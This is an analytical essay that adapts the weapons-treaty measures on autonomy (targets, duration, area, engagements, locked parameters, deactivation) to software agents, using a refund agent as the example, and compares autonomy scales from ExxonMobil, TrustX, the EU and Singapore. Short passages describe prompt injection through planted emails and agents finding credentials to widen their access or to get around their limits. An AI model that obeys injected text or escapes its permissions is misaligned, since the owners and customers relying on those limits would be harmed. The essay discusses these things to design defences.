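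The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if an army activates a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to set it off, or if the user does not know what else in the area could trigger a strike. Limits on area and time make it feasible for the user to find out what could trigger one.

Limits also matter for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Some states insist on assessing the advantage of an attack as a whole, not strike by strike. The ICRC replies that an attack as a whole must still be a finite event with defined limits. An army that sends loitering munitions against several radars to breach one air-defence system may take that wider aim into account for each strike. If the strikes share no such aim, the army has to justify each one separately.

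The legal duty does not apply to a shop owner, but much of the practical reasoning does. An owner who leaves a refund agent running overnight has to decide in advance what it may do. She may accept a few mistaken refunds because the agent saves her a week of work, but she can make that comparison only if she has set a time period and a maximum loss, and an instruction like "Settle complaints from now on" sets neither.

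One reason to set looser limits for agents is that the owner can often correct a mistake, for example by paying a customer whom the agent wrongly refused, whereas a commander cannot reverse a strike. The owner can also check a sample of the agent's decisions every morning and tighten the limits if she finds errors. The ICRC's reasoning applies much more strongly to actions that she cannot undo, such as sending a customer's address to the wrong person.

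### Six measures and their counterparts

The agent columns below apply the December measures to software, with the refund agent as the example. Neither the ICRC nor any government in the talks proposed these columns.

| December 2025 measure | What enforces it in a weapon | Counterpart for an agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of targets | Target profile | Permitted kinds of action and object | Refunds of up to 50 euros on existing orders |
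| Duration | Fuel, battery or timer | Access that expires | Access ends after seven days unless the owner renews it |
| Geographical scope | Range, or the place where it lies | Accounts, files and tools it can reach | One mailbox and one payment account |
| Number of engagements | Number of warheads | Caps on actions and spending | 40 refunds and 1,000 euros a week |
| No significant change of mission parameters | Locked settings | Instructions, tools and caps that the agent cannot edit | Only the owner can raise the 50-euro limit |
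| Timely deactivation | Off switch or self-destruct mechanism | Revocation of access | Owner can cut off the payment account from her phone |

A Harpy has one warhead and limited fuel, so it can strike only once even if its crew forgets to set any limits. Someone has to choose every limit in the refund agent's column, and if the owner skips one, the agent runs without it.

The ICRC also wants armies to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians. The closest equivalent for an agent is a test environment, such as a copy of the shop's database with invented customers and a payment account that moves no real money. The agent's mistakes there harm no one. But it can't pay any refunds until the owner connects it to real customers, so this measure is mainly useful for testing an agent and for work that never needs to leave the copy.

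### Accounts as territory

Limiting an agent's accounts and permissions is an imperfect substitute for limiting a weapon to an area on the ground. Distance protects people from a weapon, so a village 50 km from a minefield is safe from its mines. Distance gives no such protection in software, where a single password can open every file in a company and let an agent reach the payroll as quickly as the mailbox.

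The area can also grow while the agent works. Suppose the owner lets the agent read a folder of old emails, and one of them contains the password for her supplier's ordering system. The agent can now place orders, although her list of permissions has not changed. To know an agent's real area, an auditor would have to follow every password and key the agent could find, which is much harder than reading a list of settings. Giving the agent its own account instead of the owner's login helps, because an auditor can then at least start from a short list.

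A fence around a minefield only has to keep civilians out, but an agent's permissions have to contain the agent itself, even if it tries many routes to finish its task.

### What cars add

Driving automation has a more developed model of operating limits than the weapons drafts. SAE International's standard J3016, which defines the six driving levels, gives each automated driving feature an "operational design domain", the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. These can include types of road, speed, weather and time of day. A shuttle that drives itself along one campus road in daylight and a taxi that serves a whole city at night can both be at level 4. Only level 5 has no such restrictions, so at lower levels the level number is of little use to a passenger who does not know the domain.

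The standard also covers what a car must do at the edge of its domain. At level 3, it prompts a person to take over. At level 4, it must reach a "minimal risk condition" even if no one takes over, for instance by stopping at the roadside.

A sensible limit for an agent would include a way to stop safely, because an abrupt stop can do damage. A mine leaves no task half done when its battery dies, but an agent that runs out of permitted actions after moving half of a company's customer records to a new system may leave staff with two incomplete copies. The agent could warn its owner when 50 actions remain, then finish or reverse the current transaction and record what is missing.

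The comparison also shows which limits another program can enforce. A payment service can refuse a transfer of 60 euros by checking only the amount. But the owner may also want the agent to handle only ordinary complaints and leave legal threats to her. The agent itself then has to recognise a legal threat, much as a self-driving car has to detect heavy rain. This kind of limit is only as reliable as the model's judgement, so it should not be the only one.

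SAE's driving domain does not cap how many journeys a car may make. If each journey carries a small risk, a thousand cars will have more accidents than one, even if every car stays within its domain. SAE's model is therefore useful for limiting area and conditions but offers little help with limiting the number of actions, which is where agents differ most from mines.

### Why a time limit alone is weaker for agents

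Most mines explode only once, so an army that scatters 10,000 such mines can cause at most 10,000 explosions, whether they stay live for a month or for thirty years. A time limit only has to reduce the chance that each mine's single explosion harms the wrong person.

An agent can keep acting for as long as it has access. The expected number of errors is the number of copies multiplied by the actions per minute, the running time and the error rate. Suppose one agent takes 2 actions a minute for 30 days and gets one action in a thousand wrong. It takes 86,400 actions and makes about 86 errors. If its owner caps it at 500 actions, the expected number of errors falls to 0.5.

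| Limit | Copies | Total actions | Expected errors at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 | 86,400 | 86 |
| 30 days | 100 | 8,640,000 | 8,640 |
| 500 actions per copy | 1 | 500 | 0.5 |
| 500 actions per copy | 100 | 50,000 | 50 |
| 500 actions shared by all copies | 100 | 500 | 0.5 |

The speed and error rate are invented, but the comparison does not depend much on them. Errors rise in proportion to both speed and the number of copies under a time limit, but with neither under a shared cap on actions.

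An owner could get the same result from a time limit of 4 hours and 10 minutes, which is how long an agent at this speed needs for 500 actions. But the two limits match only while the agent's speed and the number of copies stay the same. If a new version is ten times as fast, the same time limit allows 5,000 actions and about 5 errors. A hundred copies at the original speed would take 500 actions in two and a half minutes, before most owners had noticed a problem.

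The cap does not guarantee an error-free result either. If each action has an independent 0.1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 500 actions is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. To keep that chance below 5%, an owner would have to stop the agent after 51 actions, which would make it useless for many jobs. For an action that must never go wrong, asking for approval each time is better than looking for a low enough cap.

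Errors are often correlated. A hundred copies of one agent share a model and an instruction, so if one copy misreads "customers who seem unhappy", the others probably will too. Suppose such a misreading has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and makes every action wrong when it does. The expected number of errors under a 500-action cap is still 0.5, but the owner will almost always see no errors and very occasionally see 500. The cap limits the worst case to 500 errors, while the 30-day limit on a hundred copies would allow 8.64 million.

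Time limits remain useful for a different reason, close to the ICRC's. The owner's instructions can go out of date if she changes her returns policy, sells the business or hires someone to handle complaints. A cap limits the volume of actions, but an agent with plenty left would carry on under the old instructions. An expiry date forces the owner to review them.

### What a cap should count

An agent's actions are harder to count than explosions. If reading a file counts as much toward the cap as paying a customer, a careful agent that reads a lot will reach the cap before a careless one. A useful cap counts only steps that change something outside the agent's own workspace. Even then, a simple counter would record one command that messages 20,000 customers as a single action, so it would be safer to count the customers.

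Some harms need a limit in their own unit, such as euros for financial loss. Five hundred refunds of 50 euros cost 25,000 euros, so a shop that could not survive such a loss also needs a limit on total spending. Under the weekly limits in the table, the agent could pay 20 refunds of 50 euros or 40 refunds of 25 euros, which both total 1,000 euros. The shop can therefore know its maximum loss without predicting the mix of complaints.

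A cap that renews every day limits the total number of actions only if it is combined with an end date. An agent limited to 500 actions a day can take 15,000 in a month, and at one error per 1,000 actions it would make about 15 errors. The daily limit does give the owner time to react if she checks every day.

The hardest problem is deciding what the cap applies to. The December draft limits the number of engagements that "LAWS can undertake autonomously". To apply that limit, one must be able to tell where one system ends and another begins, which Sari doubts is always possible. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), he observes that earlier drafts described functionally integrated components, whereas the adopted report refers to components "operating together". The Chair thought the two phrases meant essentially the same thing.

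Sari disagrees, because the new phrase could cover much looser arrangements. In a network of sensors, analysis software and weapons, one component may identify a target, another may validate it and a third may attack. These roles can shift with the circumstances, so it may be unclear in advance which combination forms the weapon system. Sari is discussing which equipment needs a legal review, but the same uncertainty affects any limit on numbers. A limit of five engagements per system would allow a swarm of 100 drones 500 engagements if each drone counts as a system, but only five if the whole swarm counts as one.

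The cluster munitions convention has a similar gap, since it caps the submunitions in each shell but not the number of shells. An owner of AI agents can close this gap more easily than an army can. She can cap the requests that a payment account or customer list accepts, without limiting the number of agents. The cap then applies to the total from all agents, including any started by other agents. This is probably the most useful change to make when adapting weapons limits to agents.

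A shared cap does not make a group of agents predictable. The ICRC warns that complex swarms may develop behaviour that people can describe only in terms of probabilities, and doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects. Similarly, AI agents that read one another's notes may pass on mistakes, so an error rate measured on a single agent may underestimate the team's error rate.

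### Instructions that stay fixed and access that ends

At first sight, the rule on mission parameters carries over well to agents. Under the December wording, the system may not significantly change these parameters without a human. An agent that breaks a task into subgoals would comply because it stays within a mission that someone has authorised, which is similar to how Turkey reads the rule for weapons. An agent that raised its own spending limit or gave itself access to another mailbox would break the rule.

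In the version of the rule that Docherty described, only a human can change the parameters. That condition is too weak, because a stranger who hides instructions in an email is also human. For agents, the rule has to name the people who may make changes, and the owner should keep the limits where neither the agent nor incoming text can alter them. A fixed prompt proves less than a weapon's locked mission parameters do, because the agent may do something else even while the saved prompt stays as the owner wrote it.

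The supplier can also change an agent by replacing its model. Under the December draft, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. The ICRC likewise wants a new legal review if a weapon's functioning changes, for example through machine learning. An owner could similarly retest the agent on old complaints whenever the supplier replaces the model. Her instructions and caps would still be based on the old model's 0.1% error rate, and the new model's rate might be different.

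Software agents are easier to deactivate than weapons in one respect, because the owner does not need to reach the agent. She can cancel its access at the bank, which will then refuse further payments. This is more dependable than telling the agent to stop, because it works even if the agent does not comply, but it cannot recall a payment that has already gone out.

Whether an intervention is "timely" also depends on how fast the agents act and how many there are. If the owner needs ten minutes to notice a problem and cancel access, one agent at 2 actions a minute takes 20 more actions, and a hundred copies take 2,000. The ICRC thinks the law may oblige an army to choose a weapon that lets a person step in. Similarly, a company could slow its agents down before payments and deletions and let them read at full speed.

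The ICRC wants weapons that people cannot switch off in time to have a back-up in case self-destruction fails, as scattered anti-personnel mines must. For an agent, expiring access can be that back-up. The owner plans to switch the agent off after the January sale, but if she forgets, its access expires on 7 February. Unlike a disabled mine, which still contains explosive, an agent without access leaves little behind, apart from any copies it has made or tasks it has scheduled elsewhere.

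### Time horizons measure something else

The evaluator METR publishes an often-quoted "time horizon" for leading AI models, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, not by how long the model works on it, so the time horizon is not a limit on running time.

A model with a time horizon of eight hours has about an even chance of completing a job that would take a programmer a full working day, though the model may need only twenty minutes. At that speed, an owner who let it run for one hour, thinking that this was an eighth of its range, would give it time to attempt three such jobs. The bank's fraud script, by contrast, can do nothing that would take a person more than a moment, but it may run for years.

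A time horizon therefore helps an owner decide which tasks to hand over, but not when access should end or how many actions to allow. It may affect those choices indirectly, since people have more reason to leave an agent unattended if it can finish longer jobs. The long unattended runs that Anthropic found among experienced Claude Code users reflect people's habits rather than what the model can do or what its permissions allow.

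### How well the limits hold

All these calculations assume that the agent stays within its limits. Unlike a spring with a set threshold, an agent may find a way around its limits that its owner has overlooked. Other people may also push a system past its limits. The ICRC warns that hacking, deceptive signals and unforeseen interactions with other systems make autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime.

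An agent that reads strangers' emails is in a similar position, so tests with honest customers may overstate how well its limits hold. Planted text misled every model at least once in the prompt-injection competition, and a limit that works only if the model follows it can fail the same way.

The reliability of a limit therefore depends heavily on where the owner puts it. A sentence in the prompt such as "do not spend more than 1,000 euros" works only if the model follows it. A payment account that contains 1,000 euros and has no overdraft limits spending even if the model ignores the sentence, misunderstands it or obeys a stranger. The account is the closest thing an agent has to a Harpy's single warhead, but it works as a limit only as long as the agent cannot find the credentials for a second account.

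## Whether to classify the system or its use, and in how many levels

If the owner of the online shop raises the balance of her payment account from 1,000 to 100,000 euros, the refund agent can do a hundred times as much financial damage, although the agent itself has not changed. Anyone assigning it an autonomy level therefore has to decide whether the level describes the agent or what its owner currently lets it do, and whether a single number can describe either.

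### One missile, two classes

Governments have classified weapons both by what they can do and by how armies use them. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva expert group, describes a missile that can recognise and attack enemy tanks. The US military calls the missile semi-autonomous if an operator identifies one tank and fires the missile at it, but autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find tanks by itself. The missile's classification changes without any alteration to the missile, whereas a Claymore needs a tripwire before it becomes a banned mine.

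The diplomats used this example to answer delegations that had called autonomous weapons inherently unpredictable. They asked whether the delegations were worried about the weapon or about an assumed way of using it. The question is fair for the tank-hunting missile, because its effects are easier to foresee when the search area is small and empty. It is less convincing for a weapon whose software behaves erratically wherever an army uses it.

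A system can also easily escape a class that depends on its use. According to *Still in pursuit of the unizonk* (Pytlak, 2018), a campaigner's report on the talks, Switzerland argued in April 2018 that the group should not rule out weapons that can change from semi-autonomous to fully autonomous. The text of September 2026 combines the two approaches, because its "is capable of" test applies to the weapon and its exclusion clause applies to the particular attack.

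Whether it is better to classify the system or its use seems to depend on who is deciding, and when. A government that buys or exports a missile cannot know how future crews will use it, so it has to consider everything the missile can do. A crew about to launch knows its target and its area. An AI agent can likewise be classified by what it could do with every permission switched on, or by the permissions that are on now.

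### ExxonMobil's two scales

Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil use separate scales for capability (C1 to C5) and allowed autonomy (A1 to A5).

| Level | What the agent can do (C) | What it may do (A) | Human's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return a result when called | Carry out a bounded task each time a person calls it | "Hands on" |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide, as in forecasting | Recommend, while people carry out every action | "Instructions on" |
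| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that people define | Carry out several steps under supervision | "Eyes on" |
| 4 | Plan and complete an open-ended job from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, with no approval of single actions | "Mind on" |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitor it and adapt | Act within policies that people authorised beforehand | "Mind off" |

At A3, an action needs a person's approval unless people can reverse it or limit its harm in some other way. At A4, even irreversible actions may go ahead without approval. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

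Reviewers grade capability first, and that grade caps the permission, so a C3 agent can get A3 at most. They then consider the possible impact, whether people can undo the agent's actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, they consider a lower level. If the risk is still too high at A1, where the procedure ends, the developers have to redesign the application. ExxonMobil uses its existing risk questionnaires to determine what counts as acceptable, so another company could follow the same steps with its own questionnaires and give the same agent a different level.

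One example from Zheng and colleagues is a system that maintains data from drilling sensors. A user can ask it to "find and fix data gaps". A supervising agent passes the request to one agent that finds the gaps, then to another that reads the logs to find out why they occurred, and finally starts a job that fills in the missing data. Each of these agents is at C3, but Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4 because together the agents break a goal into parts and pursue it to the end. Rating the whole system is a sensible way to treat the marketing example, in which a company splits one risky agent into three that each look harmless.

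The company deploys this system at A3, where a supervisor approves consequential repairs and can step in or reverse them. A4 was unacceptable because an unsupervised repair job can corrupt other data downstream. Zheng and colleagues say that A2 would also work. The system would then find the same gaps and recommend the same repairs, but employees would carry them out. The agent's grade is therefore C4/A3 under the first set of permissions and C4/A2 under the second, and the company can switch between them without retesting the agent's capability.

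The weapons criterion of who selects the target separates the two settings less neatly. At A2, an employee decides on every repair, but at A3 the system can make reversible repairs without asking, so an employee has chosen the gap only if she approved that particular job. Reversibility also helps only if someone notices the mistake, and Zheng and colleagues list silent losses of data quality among the dangers.

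In a second example, the company holds an agent at C3/A2 that helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. The agent could carry out tasks itself, but a mistake in sizing equipment cannot be undone once the equipment is down the well, and there is no independent record to check the agent's conclusions against. In both examples the agent is one level below its cap, though Zheng and colleagues say this is not a rule.

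The cap works badly for simple systems. The bank's fraud script is C1 because it recognises patterns, so it may act only when a person calls it, but such scripts run unattended for years, as mines do. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tight scope, but their table doesn't allow this at C1. The order of the lowest permissions is also odd, because an agent that deletes a file on command is at A1, while one that can only suggest which files to delete is at A2.

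These faults can be fixed, and the separation is worth keeping. Staff can use the permission to decide how closely to supervise an agent today, and the capability grade to judge what they would face if a permission failed or someone widened it. Capability alone would be a poor basis for everyday rules, since Zheng and colleagues already put the most advanced coding agents at C4 and a new model can raise an agent's grade without its owner doing anything.

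### Why the United States and Switzerland rejected levels

In its 2024 submission to the United Nations, the United States said it would not be useful to define autonomous weapons by "levels" of autonomy. It argued that technical criteria might become obsolete and that the law is concerned with what people use a weapon to do, the same reasons it gave for the definitions in the American directive. The submission repeats a comparison the United States made in 2017, that it makes no legal difference whether a rocket burns solid or liquid fuel. The US military wrote its own definition after surveying its practice, and meant it to describe systems such as the Phalanx ship's gun.

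Switzerland reached a similar view, although it has supported a binding treaty and the United States has not. In a statement of 27 August 2018 that Sari quotes, the Swiss delegation said that autonomy as such was not the issue: "What matters is the nature of the tasks that are performed autonomously."

The GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) gives the best reason for this view. Delegations observed that a semi-autonomous machine can be highly autonomous in the functions that matter most, while a highly autonomous machine can have no autonomy in them. For example, a drone might take off, avoid storms, refuel and land without help but fire only when a pilot picks a target and presses a button. A gun might need soldiers to drive it into place, load it and aim it at a valley, but then shoot at whatever its sensor recognises. The drone does far more by itself, but lawyers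 worry about the gun, so an overall level would probably rank the two the wrong way round.

In March 2019, the expert group's chair asked delegations whether autonomy was an attribute of a whole weapon system or of its separate tasks, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019). If autonomy belongs to tasks, a weapon has several levels at once.

Even the human side of the scale may need more than one measure. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but according to the American submission, no fixed level suits every weapon. The submission also separates judgment from control. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each recommended strike has control but exercises hardly any judgment. An American system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground removes the pilot's control for a few seconds but does what the pilot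 intends. A user who approves an agent's payments without reading them also has control but exercises hardly any judgment, though she would count as an approver on Feng's scale of user roles.

A scale also has a political weakness, because governments can agree to regulate only its top. Pytlak reports that in April 2018 Bulgaria, Italy and Kazakhstan wanted to concentrate on fully autonomous weapons, which Bulgaria said did not exist. China proposed a definition that included total autonomy and the impossibility of stopping the weapon. If both were required, a manufacturer could avoid the definition by adding an off switch. Brazil wanted to fix the point on the scale at which a weapon becomes autonomous. Sierra Leone thought this pointless, since autonomy can rise or fall gradually, and preferred to look at the level of harm.

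### What levels are good for

The diplomats needed to decide what a treaty would cover, and one well-placed line is enough for that. A company with hundreds of agents needs a scheme that all its reviewers can apply consistently, including lawyers and risk managers as well as engineers. Zheng and colleagues kept their levels few for this reason. An employee who has never read the framework can probably guess what "eyes on" requires.

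Levels also let duties increase in steps. A company might require a log at A1, a tested way to reverse actions at A3 and a director's signature at A4. Staff would know in advance what moving an agent from A2 to A3 would require, and could move it back down if conditions changed.

The American worry about obsolete criteria applies to the C levels more than the A levels. Zheng and colleagues deliberately leave specific models and benchmarks out of their definitions, and a rule that a person must approve irreversible actions will mean the same thing whichever model runs the agent. The Swiss objection is harder to answer, because an agent that sorts holiday photographs and one that sorts asylum applications could both be at A4.

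### Eighteen profiles and one scale

A different difficulty appears when one tries to turn the weapons criteria into a scale. Give each criterion a few values, with higher numbers for more independence:

- **Trigger:** 0 if the owner or her staff start each run, 1 if outsiders or events can.
- **Selection:** 0 if people name the objects, 1 if they describe a class, 2 if the agent decides for itself what to look for.
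- **Limits:** 0 if tight limits apply that the agent cannot change, 1 if only some do, 2 if none do.

That makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible profiles. One profile is clearly more autonomous than another only if it is at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. Three agents illustrate how this rule leaves some profiles without a clear order.

| Agent | Trigger | Selection | Limits |
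|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent told to fix one named bug, no limits | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The same coding agent with some limits | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Refund agent with expiring access and a capped account | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The unlimited coding agent is clearly more autonomous than the partly limited one. But it cannot be ranked against the refund agent, which is more autonomous on trigger and selection but has tighter limits.

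A scale still has to rank the two agents, and it could do so by adding up the numbers. If every step counts as one point, both agents score 2. If limits count double, the coding agent scores 4 and the refund agent 2. If selection counts double instead, the coding agent scores 2 and the refund agent 3. The ranking changes with the weights even though the agents stay the same.

Giving the same level to any two agents that cannot be ranked against each other does not remove the need for weights. The refund agent cannot be ranked against either coding agent, so all three would share a level, although one coding agent is clearly above the other. To keep the two coding agents on separate levels, the scale's designer must therefore decide how much a looser limit matters compared with a different trigger or a broader choice of objects.

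This problem is common. The 18 profiles form 153 pairs, and 63 of them (about 41%) have no clear order.

Real software gives a similar result. Cihon and colleagues scored ten applications as lower, middle or higher on five attributes, which allows 243 profiles. They did not test whether the applications could be ranked, but by their published scores, 18 of the 45 pairs have a clear order, 2 are ties and 25 cannot be ranked. For example, AutoGen Studio is clearly more autonomous than Composio but cannot be ranked against Letta. Letta is more autonomous in that its agents' interactions have no set end, but less autonomous in that users get a better view of them.

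Some of the pairs that cannot be ranked may result from the scoring. The raters agreed only moderately on observability (kappa = 0.47), and removing that attribute reduces the number of such pairs from 25 to 11. Using fewer criteria makes ranking easier but leaves out facts that someone thought worth recording.

Weighting the different kinds of freedom can be legitimate. The shop owner could estimate how much money each kind costs her and rank her agents by expected loss. Those weights would suit her shop but would be wrong for a hospital, where a single mistaken choice of patient may matter more than any number of small payments. Weights become a problem when someone publishes one scale for everybody and builds them into the definitions of the levels, where readers can't see them.

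### A threshold, a profile or risk tiers

A yes-or-no threshold needs fewer decisions than a scale. A regulator could impose extra duties on every agent that acts on objects nobody has named, which would cover 12 of the 18 profiles. Developers would know whether the duties applied to them. But the rule would cover a refund agent with a tiny budget and miss the coding agent with no limits. Adding "or has no limits" would bring in the coding agent and raise the number of covered profiles to 14. The threshold would then exclude only four profiles and impose the same duties on all the others.

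Keeping the profile means nobody has to weight the criteria, for example by deciding whether an open trigger is worse than a loose budget. Each criterion can carry its own duty instead. If outsiders can trigger the agent, the owner tests it with hostile messages. If it searches for members of a class, she measures how often it picks the wrong ones. If it has no enforced limits, she sets some or stays to supervise.

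However, a profile is harder to remember and to print on a label. Separate duties may also miss dangers that arise from a combination of properties. An agent that strangers can trigger, that chooses what to act on and that has no limits is probably more dangerous than one would expect from considering each property alone.

Risk tiers are a compromise. In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which Liu, Saxena and Asthana of the Responsible AI Institute published in July 2026, an assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. These include its autonomy, its authority to act, how many systems it reaches, how widely it could do harm, whether people can undo its actions, how long it remembers things and how sensitive its data are. The assessor also assigns the agent one of Feng's five levels.

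A single score of 3, or a rating of L5, puts the agent in the high-risk tier. An agent with eleven scores of 1 and one score of 3 averages 1.17, so using the average alone would hide its one serious danger. Higher tiers have stricter controls. Examples include audit logs for the low tier, an off switch for the medium tier and outside validation for the high tier.

The average cannot help to separate low from medium risk under Liu and colleagues' published rules, although they say it still does. An agent is low-risk only if every score is 1, and any score of 2 makes it at least medium-risk. The tier therefore depends on the highest score, apart from the adjustments for Feng's levels.

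This makes the scheme strict. Twelve dimensions with three scores each allow 531,441 combinations. Even before counting L5, only one is low-risk, 4,095 are medium and 527,345, over 99%, are high. The share of real agents that are high-risk could be much smaller, because they will not be spread evenly across the combinations. But the refund agent is presumably high-risk, because it can carry out payments, and it would remain so even if its owner cut the maximum refund from 50 euros to 5.

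The highest-score rule has weights too, though they are less visible. An assistant that only reads public documents, with a person approving each step, reaches the high tier if it has long-term memory, which puts it in the same tier as an agent that makes irreversible payments across a whole company. A regulator who wants to miss as few dangerous agents as possible may accept that. But a company with one safety team will have to go back to the twelve scores to decide which of its high-risk agents to examine first.

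TrustX has a weaker rule for groups of agents than ExxonMobil does. It gives a group the highest tier of any member, so harmless members can't lower the tier of a group that contains a dangerous agent. But the rule doesn't account for danger that comes from what medium-risk agents do together. None of the twelve dimensions records who can trigger the agent.

### The EU AI Act and Singapore's guidance

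European law mentions autonomy but does not divide it into numbered levels. The AI Act's definition covers systems with varying degrees of autonomy, which Cihon and colleagues cite as an example of regulators' interest in independence from human involvement. The Act does not define "AI agent", but the European Commission has confirmed that agents can fall fully under it, as the law firm ECIJA explains in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026).

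The strictest duties for permitted systems depend largely on what a system is for. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* lists the areas in which AI systems can count as high-risk, including employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and migration. An agent that ranks job applicants works in a listed area even if a recruiter makes every final decision. The refund agent, which pays customers while its owner sleeps, probably does not. The two agents' autonomy levels alone would suggest the opposite result. This approach is close to the Swiss position on weapons.

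According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of high-risk system. Transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 to agents that interact with people or generate content, which would include the refund agent if it answers customers itself.

The Commission does treat autonomy level and tool use as relevant factors for the general-purpose models on which most agents run. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that such a model and the agent built on it are regulated separately. The model's provider has one set of obligations, and if the agent is high-risk, its provider and the organisation that deploys it have others. This division resembles ExxonMobil's in that a model's general abilities and an agent's intended use can each create duties. But the Act classifies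 an agent as high-risk based on its intended use, not on the permissions a particular owner has switched on.

Singapore's guidance, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, puts more emphasis on those permissions. It has a section on containing risk through an agent's limits and permissions. The government launched it on 22 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum and called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) summarises the guidance as saying that organisations should assess each use of an agent separately, then restrict the agent's tools, permissions, surroundings and range of actions.

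The level of autonomy is only one factor in that assessment. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm that advises developers entering Singapore, also lists the field's tolerance for error, access to sensitive data, the scope and reversibility of the agent's actions, and the complexity of its task. This list is effectively a profile, and it would separate the photograph sorter from the asylum sorter. It does not include who can trigger the agent, so the owner of the refund agent would have to add that any customer with an email address can.
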